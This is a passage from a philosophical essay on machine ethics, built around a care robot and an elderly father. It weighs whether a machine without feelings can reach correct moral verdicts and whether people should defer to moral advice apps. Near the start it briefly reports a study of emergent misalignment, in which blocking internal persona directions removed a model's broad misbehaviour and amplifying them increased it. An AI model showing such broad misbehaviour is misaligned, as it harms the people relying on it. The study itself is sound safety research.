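Any set of tests is finite, so testing can't fully solve Wittgenstein's problem for machines or for people. The father's family can't test a human carer in every situation, and they trust her partly because other people have usually turned out to work in the same way. They lack this background knowledge about a machine, but looking inside it may provide a substitute. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that exist before any harmful retraining. Blocking these directions during the retraining reduced the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero, and strengthening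 them in a model without that retraining raised the rate to as high as 45.4%. Evidence like this can show why a model continued a pattern as it did, which its record alone can't.

### Where Graff would still use machines

Graff offers two rough guides for picking out the public decisions in which he would still accept machines. The decision should belong to *public morality*, meaning that someone makes it on behalf of an organisation and not as a friend or relative, and people should not want officials to use their own discretion in making it. A public official usually doesn't know the people affected, so she should rely on considerations that most of them would recognise, and there are fewer of those to list.

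Under these guides, a machine could decide which of forty patients a nurse visits first, but it shouldn't decide whether to tell the daughter her father's secret. Some cases are harder to classify. A company with robots in ten thousand homes makes a public decision about private lives when it chooses how they will all respond to a first refusal. Graff accepts that other reasons can outweigh his guides. He thinks, for instance, that driving may call for personal discretion, but that society might still choose driverless cars because they would save many lives.

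Even in public decisions, he would use rules or a hybrid design, because he doubts that a machine trained only on examples would generalise well. His position seems too strict now that researchers can test generalisation more thoroughly. The order of a nurse's visits depends on a fairly short list of facts, so designers could test a trained model on a large share of the combinations likely to arise and compare it with the checklist it would replace.

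## The objection that modelling a feeling is not having it

The care robot can work out that the father would be angry and frightened if it rang his daughter. Presumably it wouldn't feel frightened for him, or guilty if the call sent him back to the nursing home. Many philosophers think a moral machine would need *phenomenal consciousness*, which is experience that feels like something to the one who has it, or at least *sentience*, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain.

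They disagree about what it would need the feelings for. The objection could mean any of these:

- Without feelings, a machine can't reach the right verdicts.
- It might reach the right verdicts, but it can't understand them.
- It can't be a moral agent, which means something that acts for moral reasons and can be responsible for what it does.

Only the claim about verdicts contradicts the original argument, which requires the machine to model feelings and promises nothing except a correct answer.

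### Which critics claim what

*The heart of an AI* states that current AI can't make appropriate moral judgements because it lacks moral emotions such as sympathy. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, describe a more cautious worry, that robots will lack capacities, such as empathy, that people need to make moral decisions. This leaves open whether a robot could make those decisions in some other way.

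The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno thinks that nobody can fully grasp the concept of moral wrongness without experiencing moral emotions, as Semler (2025) explains in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*.

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines creatures that behave exactly as people do, giving to charity and betraying their friends, but feel nothing. She argues that they wouldn't be moral agents, and that algorithms, which resemble them in some respects, aren't either. She says that one has to know what pain is like to understand what it means to hurt someone, and that a machine's values could only be "items on a list", perhaps each with a numerical weight.

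Véliz's main argument is about understanding and her conclusion is about agency, but she also makes a claim about verdicts, that nothing without sentience could identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately. She therefore thinks that Moor's explicit ethical agents, which can work out what to do, are the same category as his full ones, which are also conscious. The proposal requires an explicit agent that isn't a full one, which is impossible if she is right.

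In *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), the philosopher John Danaher sets out Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser's case against autonomous weapons. The three argue that computers can't exercise moral judgement, but they take no position on whether that is because judgement needs consciousness, practical wisdom or something else. They accept that a weapon might make fewer mistakes than a soldier about whom to shoot and when, but their objection about agency would remain, because the weapon wouldn't act for the right reasons. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier, who is unmoved by the harm he does.

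In *Can Robotic AI Systems Be Virtuous and Why Does This Matter?*, Constantinescu and Crisp (2022) follow Aristotle's view that a virtuous person does the right things, with the right feelings and in the right way. They conclude that a robot can behave virtuously but can't be virtuous, a claim about agency as well as feeling.

Mark Coeckelbergh argues that if morality depends on emotions, robots that only follow rules would be "psychopathic" and therefore dangerous. But he thinks robots might one day learn to appear to have emotions, and that this would be less troubling than it sounds, because people also rely on appearances when they judge each other.

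### Whether the verdicts would be wrong

Véliz expects a machine without feelings to go wrong because it would have to follow stand-ins for what matters. A programmer who wants it to avoid causing suffering might tell it not to make people cry. But vaccinating children is right even though it makes them cry.

This repeats the argument against rulebooks, which has little force against a language model because the model doesn't work from a rule about crying and was trained on a great deal of text about vaccination. Véliz's own thought experiment also counts against her. A zombie copy of a wise and kind woman would behave exactly as she does, so it would give the same verdicts. Véliz accepts that such a copy is conceivable but doubts that anyone will ever build a machine that matches people so completely. That prediction about engineering doesn't show that correct verdicts require feelings.

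An example from war gives the critics a better argument. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, describes the example, which the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus borrowed from Michael Walzer. A soldier has a naked enemy soldier in his sights. The laws of war allow him to shoot, but he may be unable to, because the other man looks helpless and human. Leveringhaus thinks a machine would fire without hesitation. The soldier's compassion seems to have made him notice something that the rules left out.

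Compassion can also be a bad guide. Leveringhaus himself wouldn't let a bank robber escape with a hostage out of pity for the robber. Now that people have described the naked soldier, a machine can learn from the description that helplessness matters. Much of what a language model learns about ethics probably comes from people who wrote about what they felt.

The critics are right that the machine depends on human feelings for its training material. If nobody had ever felt compassion, it would have had nothing to learn from. But it doesn't follow that the machine needs feelings of its own. It would be at a disadvantage mainly in situations so new that nobody has yet reacted to them, which may include robots keeping secrets from a patient's family. A person can imagine being the patient's daughter and notice feeling spied on or shut out, whereas a machine has to predict that reaction from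 people's reactions to other things.

Semler adds that people often recognise what matters without feeling it. They can learn from a report that a stranger is in pain, or see from a description that a government has violated someone's rights. She also cites Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who argues that military robots might behave more ethically than soldiers because the robots wouldn't be frightened or frustrated.

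### People who feel less guilt

Coeckelbergh's comparison with psychopaths suggests a way to test the claim about verdicts. Psychologists usually measure psychopathy with a checklist that an interviewer fills in, partly from the person's records. People with high scores tend to be callous and impulsive, and report less guilt and empathy than others.

Semler discusses the philosopher Elisa Aaltola's distinction between *cognitive empathy*, the ability to represent what someone else feels, and *affective empathy*, the ability to share the feeling. Aaltola describes psychopaths as good at representing feelings and bad at sharing them. A robot that predicted the father's fear without feeling any would be an extreme case of the same thing. If people need affective empathy to tell right from wrong, psychopaths should be bad at telling them apart.

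In 1995, the psychologist James Blair reported that they do. He tested 20 patients in English high-security hospitals, 10 of whom were psychopaths, using short stories about schoolchildren. In some stories a child did something morally wrong, such as hitting another child, and in others a child only broke a convention, such as not talking in class. Blair asked whether the act would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Even young children usually answer that talking would be all right but hitting wouldn't.

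The other patients drew this distinction, but the psychopaths mostly didn't. They were too strict, and treated talking in class as wrong even if the teacher allowed it. Blair suggested that they may have been trying to show how well they had learned the rules, since they wanted to be released. They were also less likely to mention the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was wrong.

Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to remove that incentive in 2012 by giving 109 prisoners a forced-choice version of the test, which made it harder to look good by condemning everything. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict their performance, though some components of the score did, as did IQ. Blair's result did not appear in this sample, which was more than five times as large as his, although the test was not identical.

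Experiments with dilemmas have also found small or inconsistent differences between psychopaths and other people. In 2010, Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser compared 14 psychopathic offenders with other offenders and with healthy people. All three groups thought it worse to harm someone through physical contact than indirectly, even when either act would save more lives. The psychopaths' pattern of answers matched the other groups'.

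Michael Koenigs and colleagues did find a difference in 2012, when they divided 24 psychopathic prisoners into two groups by how anxious they were. Both groups were more willing than 24 other prisoners to approve of indirect harm. Only the 12 less anxious psychopaths were also more willing to approve of direct physical harm for a greater total benefit. Their answers aren't necessarily mistaken, because many utilitarians would give the same ones.

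All these groups are very small. In 2018, Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld combined the results of many studies and found that psychopathy was weakly related to moral judgement, with correlations between 0.1 and 0.2. A correlation of 0.2 means that differences in psychopathy account for about 4% of the differences in people's judgements.

The evidence therefore counts against the view that someone needs a normal amount of guilt and sympathy to tell right from wrong. It is much weaker evidence about a machine, because psychopaths are conscious. They feel pain, pleasure and anger, and most of them probably feel some guilt. Véliz makes this reply herself, since she holds only that sentience is necessary for moral agency, not that it is enough. She adds that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous, so a weaker sense of pain may contribute to their indifference.

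She also suggests that psychopaths can report what other people consider wrong without having any moral conviction. If so, they are fairly good examples of what the proposal needs, something that gets the answer right, even though they are poor examples of moral agents. However, the experiments mostly measure agreement with ordinary opinion, often about easy cases. Knowing that hitting a classmate is worse than talking in class wouldn't help anyone make a harder decision, such as when to ring the daughter.

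Psychopaths show that someone can make reasonably good moral judgements and still behave terribly. A robot might have the same problem, though probably for different reasons. Semler notes that psychopaths are also bad at governing themselves in other ways, so their bad conduct may not be due to a lack of empathy.

Language models provide a more direct test than psychopaths do, because they already give sensible verdicts on many written cases. If they feel nothing, those verdicts didn't require feelings, and if they do feel something, which nobody can rule out completely, the objection doesn't apply to them. They also make many mistakes, but the best-documented ones, such as changing a verdict when someone moves the instructions to another part of the prompt, don't seem to come from too little sympathy.

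### Knowing about pain without feeling it

Semler's paper is the most thorough defence of the view that a machine without feelings could understand morality. It is partly an answer to Véliz, who supervised her doctoral thesis. Semler considers four capacities that moral agency seems to require: acting, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons, and understanding them. She argues that something could have all four without phenomenal consciousness.

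On her account, having a concept roughly means being able to use it accurately and flexibly. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Some moral concepts, such as equality, have no obvious connection with any sensation. Others do, but people can have the concept without the sensation, just as someone can know what sandpaper is, and that it is rough, without ever having touched any.

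Pain is the hardest case for Semler, who concedes that a machine that had never felt pain would lack part of the concept. But she points out that people have two ways of thinking about pain, one for their own and one for other people's. A machine could have the second, and know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. She thinks this is enough for it to know its obligations.

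This seems mostly right in the father's case. The robot could know that he finds the dizziness unpleasant, that he dreads falling, and that he will avoid the tablet because of both. It would have more trouble knowing how bad the dizziness is. Semler quotes the philosopher Lidal Dror, who says it matters that "(and perhaps how much)" someone was hurt, not exactly what the hurt feels like. But how much someone was hurt is often the difficult part to judge. A carer who has been both dizzy and lonely has some idea which is worse, whereas the robot would have to rely on what people report and on what they give up to avoid each.

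However, the carer's own experience could easily mislead her. She may have been dizzy at thirty, when a fall would only have bruised her. She would do better to ask the father, and the robot can do that too. The robot has never felt anything, which is a handicap here, but probably not a large one.

Rodogno argues that someone without moral emotions would miss part of what it means for an act to be wrong. He compares this person to an imagined blind woman with a device that gives her the frequency of the light reflected by whatever she touches. She could say correctly that tomatoes are red and draw most of the conclusions about colours that sighted people draw. But he thinks she couldn't grasp why some colours make people calm or cheerful, because that depends on how the colours look.

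Semler replies that this sets the standard too high, since nobody would say that the blind woman has no concept of red at all. She could also learn that blue calms people and work out for herself that red might suggest anger, because blood and fire are red. Semler adds that nobody has shown that a machine without emotions would use the word "wrong" incorrectly.

These replies are persuasive about verdicts, because if the woman can learn or infer everything that sighted people say about colours, whatever she is missing makes no difference to her answers. They are less persuasive about understanding, because Rodogno can agree that she would answer correctly and still insist that she doesn't understand what she is saying.

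Semler makes "understanding" more precise with a list of abilities from Alison Hills, her other supervisor. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can also work out from the reasons that the act is wrong, say why when told that it is wrong, and do both for similar cases. These abilities don't obviously require feelings. A robot that had them could explain why it matters that the father is clear-headed, and could apply the same reasoning to a woman who refuses an operation.

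Véliz could accept the list and say that it leaves out the essential thing, some experience of pleasure and pain to start from. She thinks people don't need to have felt every kind of pain, since a man can sympathise with a woman in labour. Semler answers that a small amount of experience gives people only a limited understanding of what others feel. Having been sad doesn't enable a person to understand severe depression, and someone with depression might reasonably resent the suggestion that it does. People also know that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although they can't imagine what its suffering is like.

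The octopus example doesn't quite settle the matter. People may care about the animal's suffering only because they know from their own lives what suffering is, which is what Véliz says. Semler admits that everyone in her examples is conscious and that her claim about a being with no experience at all is partly speculative. She reasonably asks her opponents to explain why even a little experience should be decisive. But anyone who thinks that understanding pain includes knowing how it feels will consider that question already answered.

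Whether the robot could understand its verdicts depends largely on what "understand" means. If understanding is a set of abilities, a machine could have it, and testers could check whether it does. If understanding includes knowing what being hurt is like, a machine without feelings lacks it by definition, but it could still give the same answers.

### Acting for reasons and caring about them

The dispute about agency starts with whether a machine without feelings can act at all. According to the standard theory, people act when their beliefs, desires and intentions cause what they do in the right way. Semler argues that these states needn't feel like anything. A woman who takes her passport to Zurich believes Switzerland is a country, but she doesn't experience the belief. A teacher who wants a marker to write on the whiteboard may feel no longing for it.

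Responding to moral reasons takes more than this. In one of Semler's examples, Aleks can go home by a quick route that will injure a bystander or a slower one that hurts nobody. He has to notice that the quick route would injure someone, count that against taking it, and be able to change his decision because of it. These abilities are close to moral competence in the weak sense, so researchers can test a machine for them.

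Véliz thinks modelling feelings is still not enough, because a reason has to matter to the person who acts on it. Suppose a robot sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. Véliz says the person's sore arms aren't a reason for the robot, which doesn't want to relieve them and has no idea what sore arms feel like. It is just following an instruction. She takes this view of motivation from David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act morally without passions.

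Semler gives two replies about motivation. First, many philosophers who follow Hume define a desire by how it combines with beliefs to produce action, not by how it feels. By that definition, a robot that kept trying to protect the father, and found another way whenever one failed, might count as wanting him to be safe. Second, people sometimes do the right thing whether or not it makes them feel better, so moral motivation can't always be the pursuit of pleasant feelings.

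The second reply doesn't refute Véliz. A woman may help a stranger without expecting to enjoy it and still be moved by a feeling such as sympathy, which is all Véliz's argument needs. The first reply is stronger, because to answer it Véliz must say what a felt desire adds apart from the feeling. She would probably answer that it adds caring, and that a desire nobody feels is only a setting that a programmer chose. But people don't choose their earliest desires either, so pointing out that the robot's came from somebody else isn't enough. The two sides still disagree about whether caring has to feel like something, and neither has an argument that should convince the other.

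Constantinescu and Crisp expect defenders of robots to object that a test requiring feelings is biased towards humans, so they set feelings aside and ask whether a robot could meet Aristotle's other conditions. They imagine a person, a stone rolling down a hill, or a robot pushing a child out of the path of a vehicle. They accept that a robot that had learned to protect children in general would be more like the person than the stone. But a virtuous person acts from a stable character built up over a whole life, and does the right thing gladly, without inner struggle. They argue that current robots have no such character and no such inner life.

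This convincingly explains why people admire someone for her virtue, but it doesn't show that she gets more answers right than a robot or a person who has to force herself to be kind. Constantinescu and Crisp do argue that robots lack the practical wisdom to judge new situations well, but that is a claim about skill, and it needs evidence about how well robots judge.

Whether it matters that a machine acts for the wrong reasons, or for none, depends partly on the alternative. Danaher compares a soldier who has good moral judgement but picks the wrong target 20% of the time, because he is slow and misreads the situation, with a weapon that has no moral judgement and picks the wrong target 5% of the time. Choosing the soldier for his better reasons would mean fifteen more wrong targets in every hundred attacks. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, adds that soldiers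 don't always act as an ideal soldier would. Purves and colleagues think there is always a serious moral reason not to let a machine make such decisions, but that a large enough improvement in results could outweigh it.

### What an unfeeling robot could and couldn't do

Semler defends the possibility of moral agents without consciousness, but she doesn't think any exist yet. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), she argues that current language models lack the beliefs and desires that intentional action requires, and that they have only minimal amounts of the moral competence that agency requires. The thesis also distinguishes moral agents that can act wrongly from those that can also be responsible for doing so. A machine might therefore become able to wrong the father before anyone could properly blame it.

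Misselhorn expects machines to remain divided in this way for the foreseeable future. She counts a chatbot that recognises when someone is in a mental crisis and offers help as a moral agent in a basic, functional sense. But it can't feel compassion or guilt, and she thinks it isn't responsible for what it does. She argues that the last human alive would still be a moral agent, but that a chatbot left running after every human had died would no longer be one, because nobody would be left to interpret its words as help.

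The claim about agency therefore holds up, at least for current machines. Even the philosopher who argues most strongly that consciousness isn't required agrees that current machines fall short of agency. The claim about verdicts has much less support, and only that claim would refute the original argument. The robot could be right to call the doctor on the fifth day even if it didn't care about the father, just as a thermometer can accurately measure his fever.

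The family would notice the robot's lack of agency in other ways. Suppose it rings the daughter too early, and the father is furious. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful robots will need to respond appropriately when people blame them. This one could take his anger as evidence that it had misjudged him and be more careful next time, but it couldn't be sorry. Véliz thinks punishing it would be theatre, since locking up a machine that doesn't value its freedom takes nothing away from it. She also warns that if people blame the robot, its designers and supervisors may escape the blame they deserve.

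Sometimes the right thing to do includes having a feeling. If the father is lonely, the best answer may be for somebody who is fond of him to sit with him for an hour. The robot could reach that verdict and call the right person. It could also sit with him itself and appear fond of him, as Coeckelbergh imagines, but that would not be what it had concluded he needed.

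## The objection that an ethical decision belongs to the person who faces it

Suppose the daughter stops trusting her own judgment. Before every decision about her father, she describes the situation to an app and does whatever it recommends. The app is usually right. Many people would think she was doing something wrong, even if they couldn't fault any of the decisions.

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) tries to explain what the mistake is. He builds on the philosopher Raimond Gaita's argument that ethics is personal in a way that science is not.

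### Adam, Brian and Charles

Sparrow compares three men who each rely on outside help. Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident and has left no instructions. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher who spent his career arguing that people should do what is best for the greatest number, although he often put his own family first. If the doctors do everything they can, he will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. If they don't, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people.

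Adam is an only child, so the decision is his. He loves his father and doesn't know what to do. A friend tells him about an app, trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, that predicts very accurately what a panel of experts would advise. Adam follows its advice and sleeps well that night.

Brian wants to know what it would cost to pay off a mortgage. He struggles with compound interest, so he uses an app to do the calculation. Charles's car is making a funny noise. He takes it to a garage that a friend recommends and follows the mechanic's advice without thinking any more about it.

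Sparrow finds only Adam's reliance shallow. Brian and Charles would be foolish to ignore the advice, because a problem in arithmetic or engineering is the same problem whoever has it, and anyone competent could solve it for them. If the advice turns out to be bad, they can tell themselves they chose sensibly. Adam can't console himself this way, because if he comes to believe he should have made the other choice, his remorse will be about what he did, not about how the app reasoned.

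In Sparrow's view, Adam may ask experts for facts, and may even ask a philosopher to explain a theory, but he must decide for himself what to do in light of what they tell him. The higher stakes in Adam's case don't explain the difference. He also has to trust the doctors about his father's chances, and nobody would call that shallow, although Zack's life depends on it.

Sparrow concludes that a moral dilemma is always a problem for a particular person, and that the force of moral advice depends partly on the life of the person giving it. Neither conclusion makes ethics a matter of opinion, since he thinks a person can't make a choice right just by approving of it.

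### Whether the app was wrong

Sparrow doesn't say what the app recommended, and his complaint about Adam would be the same even if the recommendation were correct. His argument therefore gives no reason to think the app's verdict was wrong.

Gaita comes closer to doing so when he holds that shallowness and sentimentality are ways of being wrong about a moral question, and not merely causes of mistakes, as tiredness can be in arithmetic. If so, perhaps nobody can fully separate Adam's answer from the way he reached it. That is plausible for some of what Adam does, such as how he tells his relatives. But if another son agonised all night and then made the same choice, the outcome for Zack and the three patients would be the same.

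It is also unclear how much Adam's fault has to do with machines. If he had phoned an aunt who once faced the same decision and obeyed her without thinking, he would have been just as shallow, even though she has all the experience Sparrow could require. If he had instead read the app's reasons, argued with them, taken new questions back to the doctors and spent the evening at his father's bedside, few people would call him shallow, even if he then followed the app's advice.

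Sparrow's argument about responsibility is stronger. Adam remains responsible for his choice whatever the app told him. The care robot is a harder case because it acts without waiting for anyone's approval. Sparrow denies that the decision is the robot's own, since a machine can't be haunted by what it has done. So when the robot keeps quiet, he would hold its designers or the family responsible, even for a situation none of them foresaw. He thinks this may be a strong reason not to use such a machine when the stakes are high enough.

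A correct verdict can also include whose decision it is. While the father is clear-headed and the danger is small, it may be up to him whether his daughter hears about the tablet. The robot could tell him so and urge him to ring her himself. A good app might have told Adam which considerations mattered and why he had to make the choice himself. Machines can give answers like these, so Sparrow's point favours some verdicts over others but doesn't show that a machine can't reach them.

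### Advice from someone who has been there

Sparrow thinks the most valuable moral advice comes from people who have faced a similar dilemma. Gaita speaks of a person "having something to say" on a subject. The same sentence can be profound from someone whose life gives it authority and banal when printed on a tea towel. People also judge advisers by their faces and voices. A machine has no such life or face, so Sparrow thinks that nobody could tell a wise machine from a foolish one, and that neither word applies to machines. At most, a machine could advise people as a book does.

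Experience helps an adviser. A friend who moved her own mother into a nursing home could tell the daughter what the Sunday visits were like and what she came to regret. The daughter might take this seriously even if she had ignored the same warning from an app. But the friend's experience is a single case and may be unusual. A language model can draw on accounts by many people, including some who were glad they had moved a parent, and this could correct for an unusual case.

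Being deeply moved by advice is also poor evidence that the advice is correct. The man who rang the father and claimed to be from the bank presumably sounded sincere. And people can recognise foolish advice without knowing anything about the adviser's life, as they did when Delphi approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents.

Sparrow could reply that these people recognised a bad answer, not a foolish adviser. That is enough for a machine that only has to produce verdicts. He also says that there is no ethical expertise and no body of ethical truths from which a machine could learn. This is hard to reconcile with his view that moral questions have right and wrong answers and that some people may be more ethical than others. If some people do judge better, a machine could learn from their judgements, although its designers would first have to identify those people.

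### Whether everyone must reach the same verdict

Adam's app would presumably give the same advice to anyone who entered the same details. That seems right if moral judgements are *universalizable*, which means that if you should do something, so should anyone relevantly like you in the same situation. Sparrow doesn't quite reject this. He says that two people in Adam's position may in a sense face different dilemmas, because their characters and histories differ. He doesn't say that they could choose differently and be equally right.

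The British philosopher Peter Winch went further in 1965, using Herman Melville's *Billy Budd* as his example, as Vaughan (2025) explains in *Moral Particulars in Literature*. Billy is an innocent sailor whose superior, Claggart, falsely accuses him of inciting mutiny. Too upset to speak, Billy hits Claggart and kills him. Captain Vere sympathises with Billy, but military law requires Billy's death, and Vere has him hanged. Winch imagined himself as the captain and concluded that he couldn't have condemned Billy. Yet he thought Vere had acted correctly, and his own conclusion didn't depend on anything Vere had overlooked.

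To many philosophers this looks like a contradiction, because Billy either ought to hang or ought not to. Bessemans (2012), in *Universalizability in Moral Judgments*, agrees with Winch that it matters what sort of person is deciding, but still finds his position inconsistent. Vaughan mentions another difficulty. Vere believed any captain in his position should do the same, and if he was right about that, Winch would have been wrong to spare Billy.

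Winch's defenders can answer that his two judgements don't conflict, since one is about what Vere ought to do and the other about what Winch ought to do. *A Renewed Objection Of Universalisability* (2006) argues that nobody has refuted him.

A defender of universal judgements could also accommodate the example by counting character among the relevant facts, so that anyone like Vere should condemn Billy and anyone like Winch should spare him. *Figuring Things Out, Morally Speaking* (2021) concludes that the demand to treat like cases alike survives challenges of this kind, though not in a very inspiring form. If the only sign that two captains differ is that they decide differently, the principle can't help either of them decide.

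The app would be limited if the right choice for Adam depends on what he is capable of doing, because the app would need that information and Adam may find it out only when he has to choose.

But "I couldn't do it" is weak evidence that someone shouldn't do it. A captain might be unable to condemn Billy because Billy was his nephew. To tell conscience from favouritism, people need standards that apply to other captains too.

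Billy could also object that he would live under one captain and hang under another for the same act. Winch's argument is about the person who decides, but equal treatment matters most to the person affected by the decision. The father could make the same complaint if his robot rang his daughter while an identical robot next door kept an identical secret.

Winch's view is more plausible when the decision mainly shapes the life of the person who makes it. One daughter might be right to give up her job to look after her father, and another might be right to keep hers. A machine could allow for this with a verdict that either choice is acceptable. Winch would probably find that too weak, since each daughter may feel that she has no real choice.

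### Taking a moral verdict on trust

Before Sparrow imagined Adam's app, Howell (2012) described a similar one in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*. His phone app, Google Morals, answers any moral question. Relying on it seems wrong to many people, even if it never makes a mistake, although relying on Google Maps seems harmless. Howell separates several things that people could ask of Google Morals. The examples here are invented.

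| What the user relies on the app for | What the daughter might ask |
|---|---|
| Facts that bear on a moral question | How dangerous is a week without the tablet? |
| Applying values she already has | I care about his safety and his independence. Which matters more here? |
| The values themselves | Does his independence matter at all? |

Howell finds the first kind of reliance unproblematic and the last kind the most troubling. Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor works from its user's own principles, so it mostly involves the second kind.

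Alison Hills, whose list of abilities Semler used to define understanding, offers one explanation of what is wrong with such reliance. In *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013), she argues that people can pass on moral knowledge by telling it to others, but usually can't pass on moral understanding that way. Understanding takes practice, like learning to swim. If the app tells the daughter not to move her father into a home, she may know that she shouldn't, yet be unable to say why or to work out whether she should hire a night nurse.

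Hills also thinks an action has full moral worth only if the person grasps the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him to does the right thing but deserves less credit. Howell disputes this. A child who has learned from a priest that lying is wrong can then tell the truth because lying is wrong, not because the priest said so.

Howell also doubts that understanding is all that matters. He imagines Ursula, who reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it but can't explain her reasons. He also imagines Urkel, who can explain everything but has no moral intuitions and has to ask the app for his basic values. Urkel understands more than Ursula, yet seems worse off. Howell thinks this is because a belief taken from the app may not connect with a person's feelings, motives and other beliefs. Someone could learn from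 the app that suffering is bad and still not care about it.

Hills and Howell both mainly criticise the person who defers. Howell says the resulting action may be perfectly good, and Hills accepts that some people should defer. She compares them to people who can't stop after one glass of wine. A temperate person would have one glass, but these people would do better to have none. Hills also describes the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, a man who is committed to opposing sexism but is bad at noticing it. Jones thinks he should believe women who tell him that another man is sexist, even if he can't see why.

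In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch makes a stronger case for deferring. He argues that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, and that this sometimes requires them to follow a better judge. Suppose the daughter judges cases like her father's correctly 70% of the time and the app does so 90% of the time. If she decides for herself, she raises the risk of wronging him from 10% to 30%. He could reasonably ask why he should bear that extra risk so that she can have more moral understanding.

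The daughter may not have to give up understanding either. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that relying on someone's word is often less than ideal, but replies to Hills that this doesn't make it bad. Nor would people necessarily understand more if they ignored reliable advice. The daughter could follow the app now and work out the reasons later, as a student can learn from the answers at the back of a textbook.

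All of this assumes that the daughter has good grounds for thinking the app is more reliable than she is. Sparrow says nobody can calculate reliability in ethics. That seems too strong, because the daughter could test the app on questions where she is confident of the answer, and Howell suggests that a good record there could justify some trust elsewhere. But she most wants help with close cases, where people disagree about the answers and current models' verdicts are least stable. Hills reports Paulina Sliwa's related view that some moral deference looks odd only because the question is controversial, and no source is clearly reliable on controversial questions of any sort. The daughter therefore has reason to be careful with the app, but her own judgement may be no more reliable.

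### Whether advice weakens judgement

Even good advice might leave a person worse at judging for herself. Aristotle thought people acquire practical wisdom by exercising it, so a machine that makes their decisions may deprive them of practice. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this loss of skill *moral deskilling*.

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, think whether this objection applies depends on how designers build the advisor. An *authority machine* tells its user what to do, so it might tell the daughter to leave her father at home. An *inspiration machine* asks questions, points out inconsistencies and raises considerations for its user to assess. It might ask the daughter what she is most afraid of and whether her father would describe the risk in the same way. Only the inspiration machine would leave her better prepared to decide without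 its help.

They cite evidence that technology can weaken or improve a skill. Habitual use of satellite navigation makes people worse at finding their own way, but professional Go players improved after seeing how AI programs played. Neither result is about ethics, and the daughter would get much poorer feedback on her choices than a Go player does.

The distinction depends on the user as well as the design. A tired daughter can ignore the questions and ask for an answer, and a thoughtful one can argue with a blunt instruction. Landes and colleagues admit that people mostly want assistants to make life easier, which an inspiration machine often won't do. It would also be a poor choice in an emergency, such as her father collapsing, when she needs an instruction.

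Yang (2026), in *Against Moral Deference*, is more optimistic. He responds to Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman, who worry that even technically perfect AI would erode practical wisdom. Yang argues that people have a decisive incentive to keep the final decision because machines can't bear responsibility. Machines could then take over tiring routine work, leaving people more attention for difficult judgements, and people could learn from cases where they disagree with the machine.

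The incentive doesn't seem decisive. Landes and colleagues mention lawyers who filed briefs written by language models without checking them, even though they were responsible for what they filed. Routine work can also teach people what to notice. If the robot handles every breakfast and pill, the daughter may never learn that her father gets dizzy when he hasn't eaten, and so know less when she has to make a difficult decision about him.

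Yang's point about disagreement is more promising. The daughter could write down her own answer and her reasons before looking at the app's. If the answers differed, she could investigate a specific question, such as whether the app had given too little weight to the three months her father spent in the home. Designers could test whether this works by having one group of users answer first and another see the advice immediately, then giving both groups new cases to decide without the app.

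Deskilling could eventually affect the verdicts too. Landes and colleagues describe Iskra Fileva's argument that people have a duty to their community to use their own moral judgement, because a community is more likely to discover its mistakes if many people are looking for them. One daughter who always follows the app makes little difference to a community's chances of finding mistakes, but if nearly everyone followed it, the app might repeat the same mistake in thousands of families, and fewer people would be able to recognise it.
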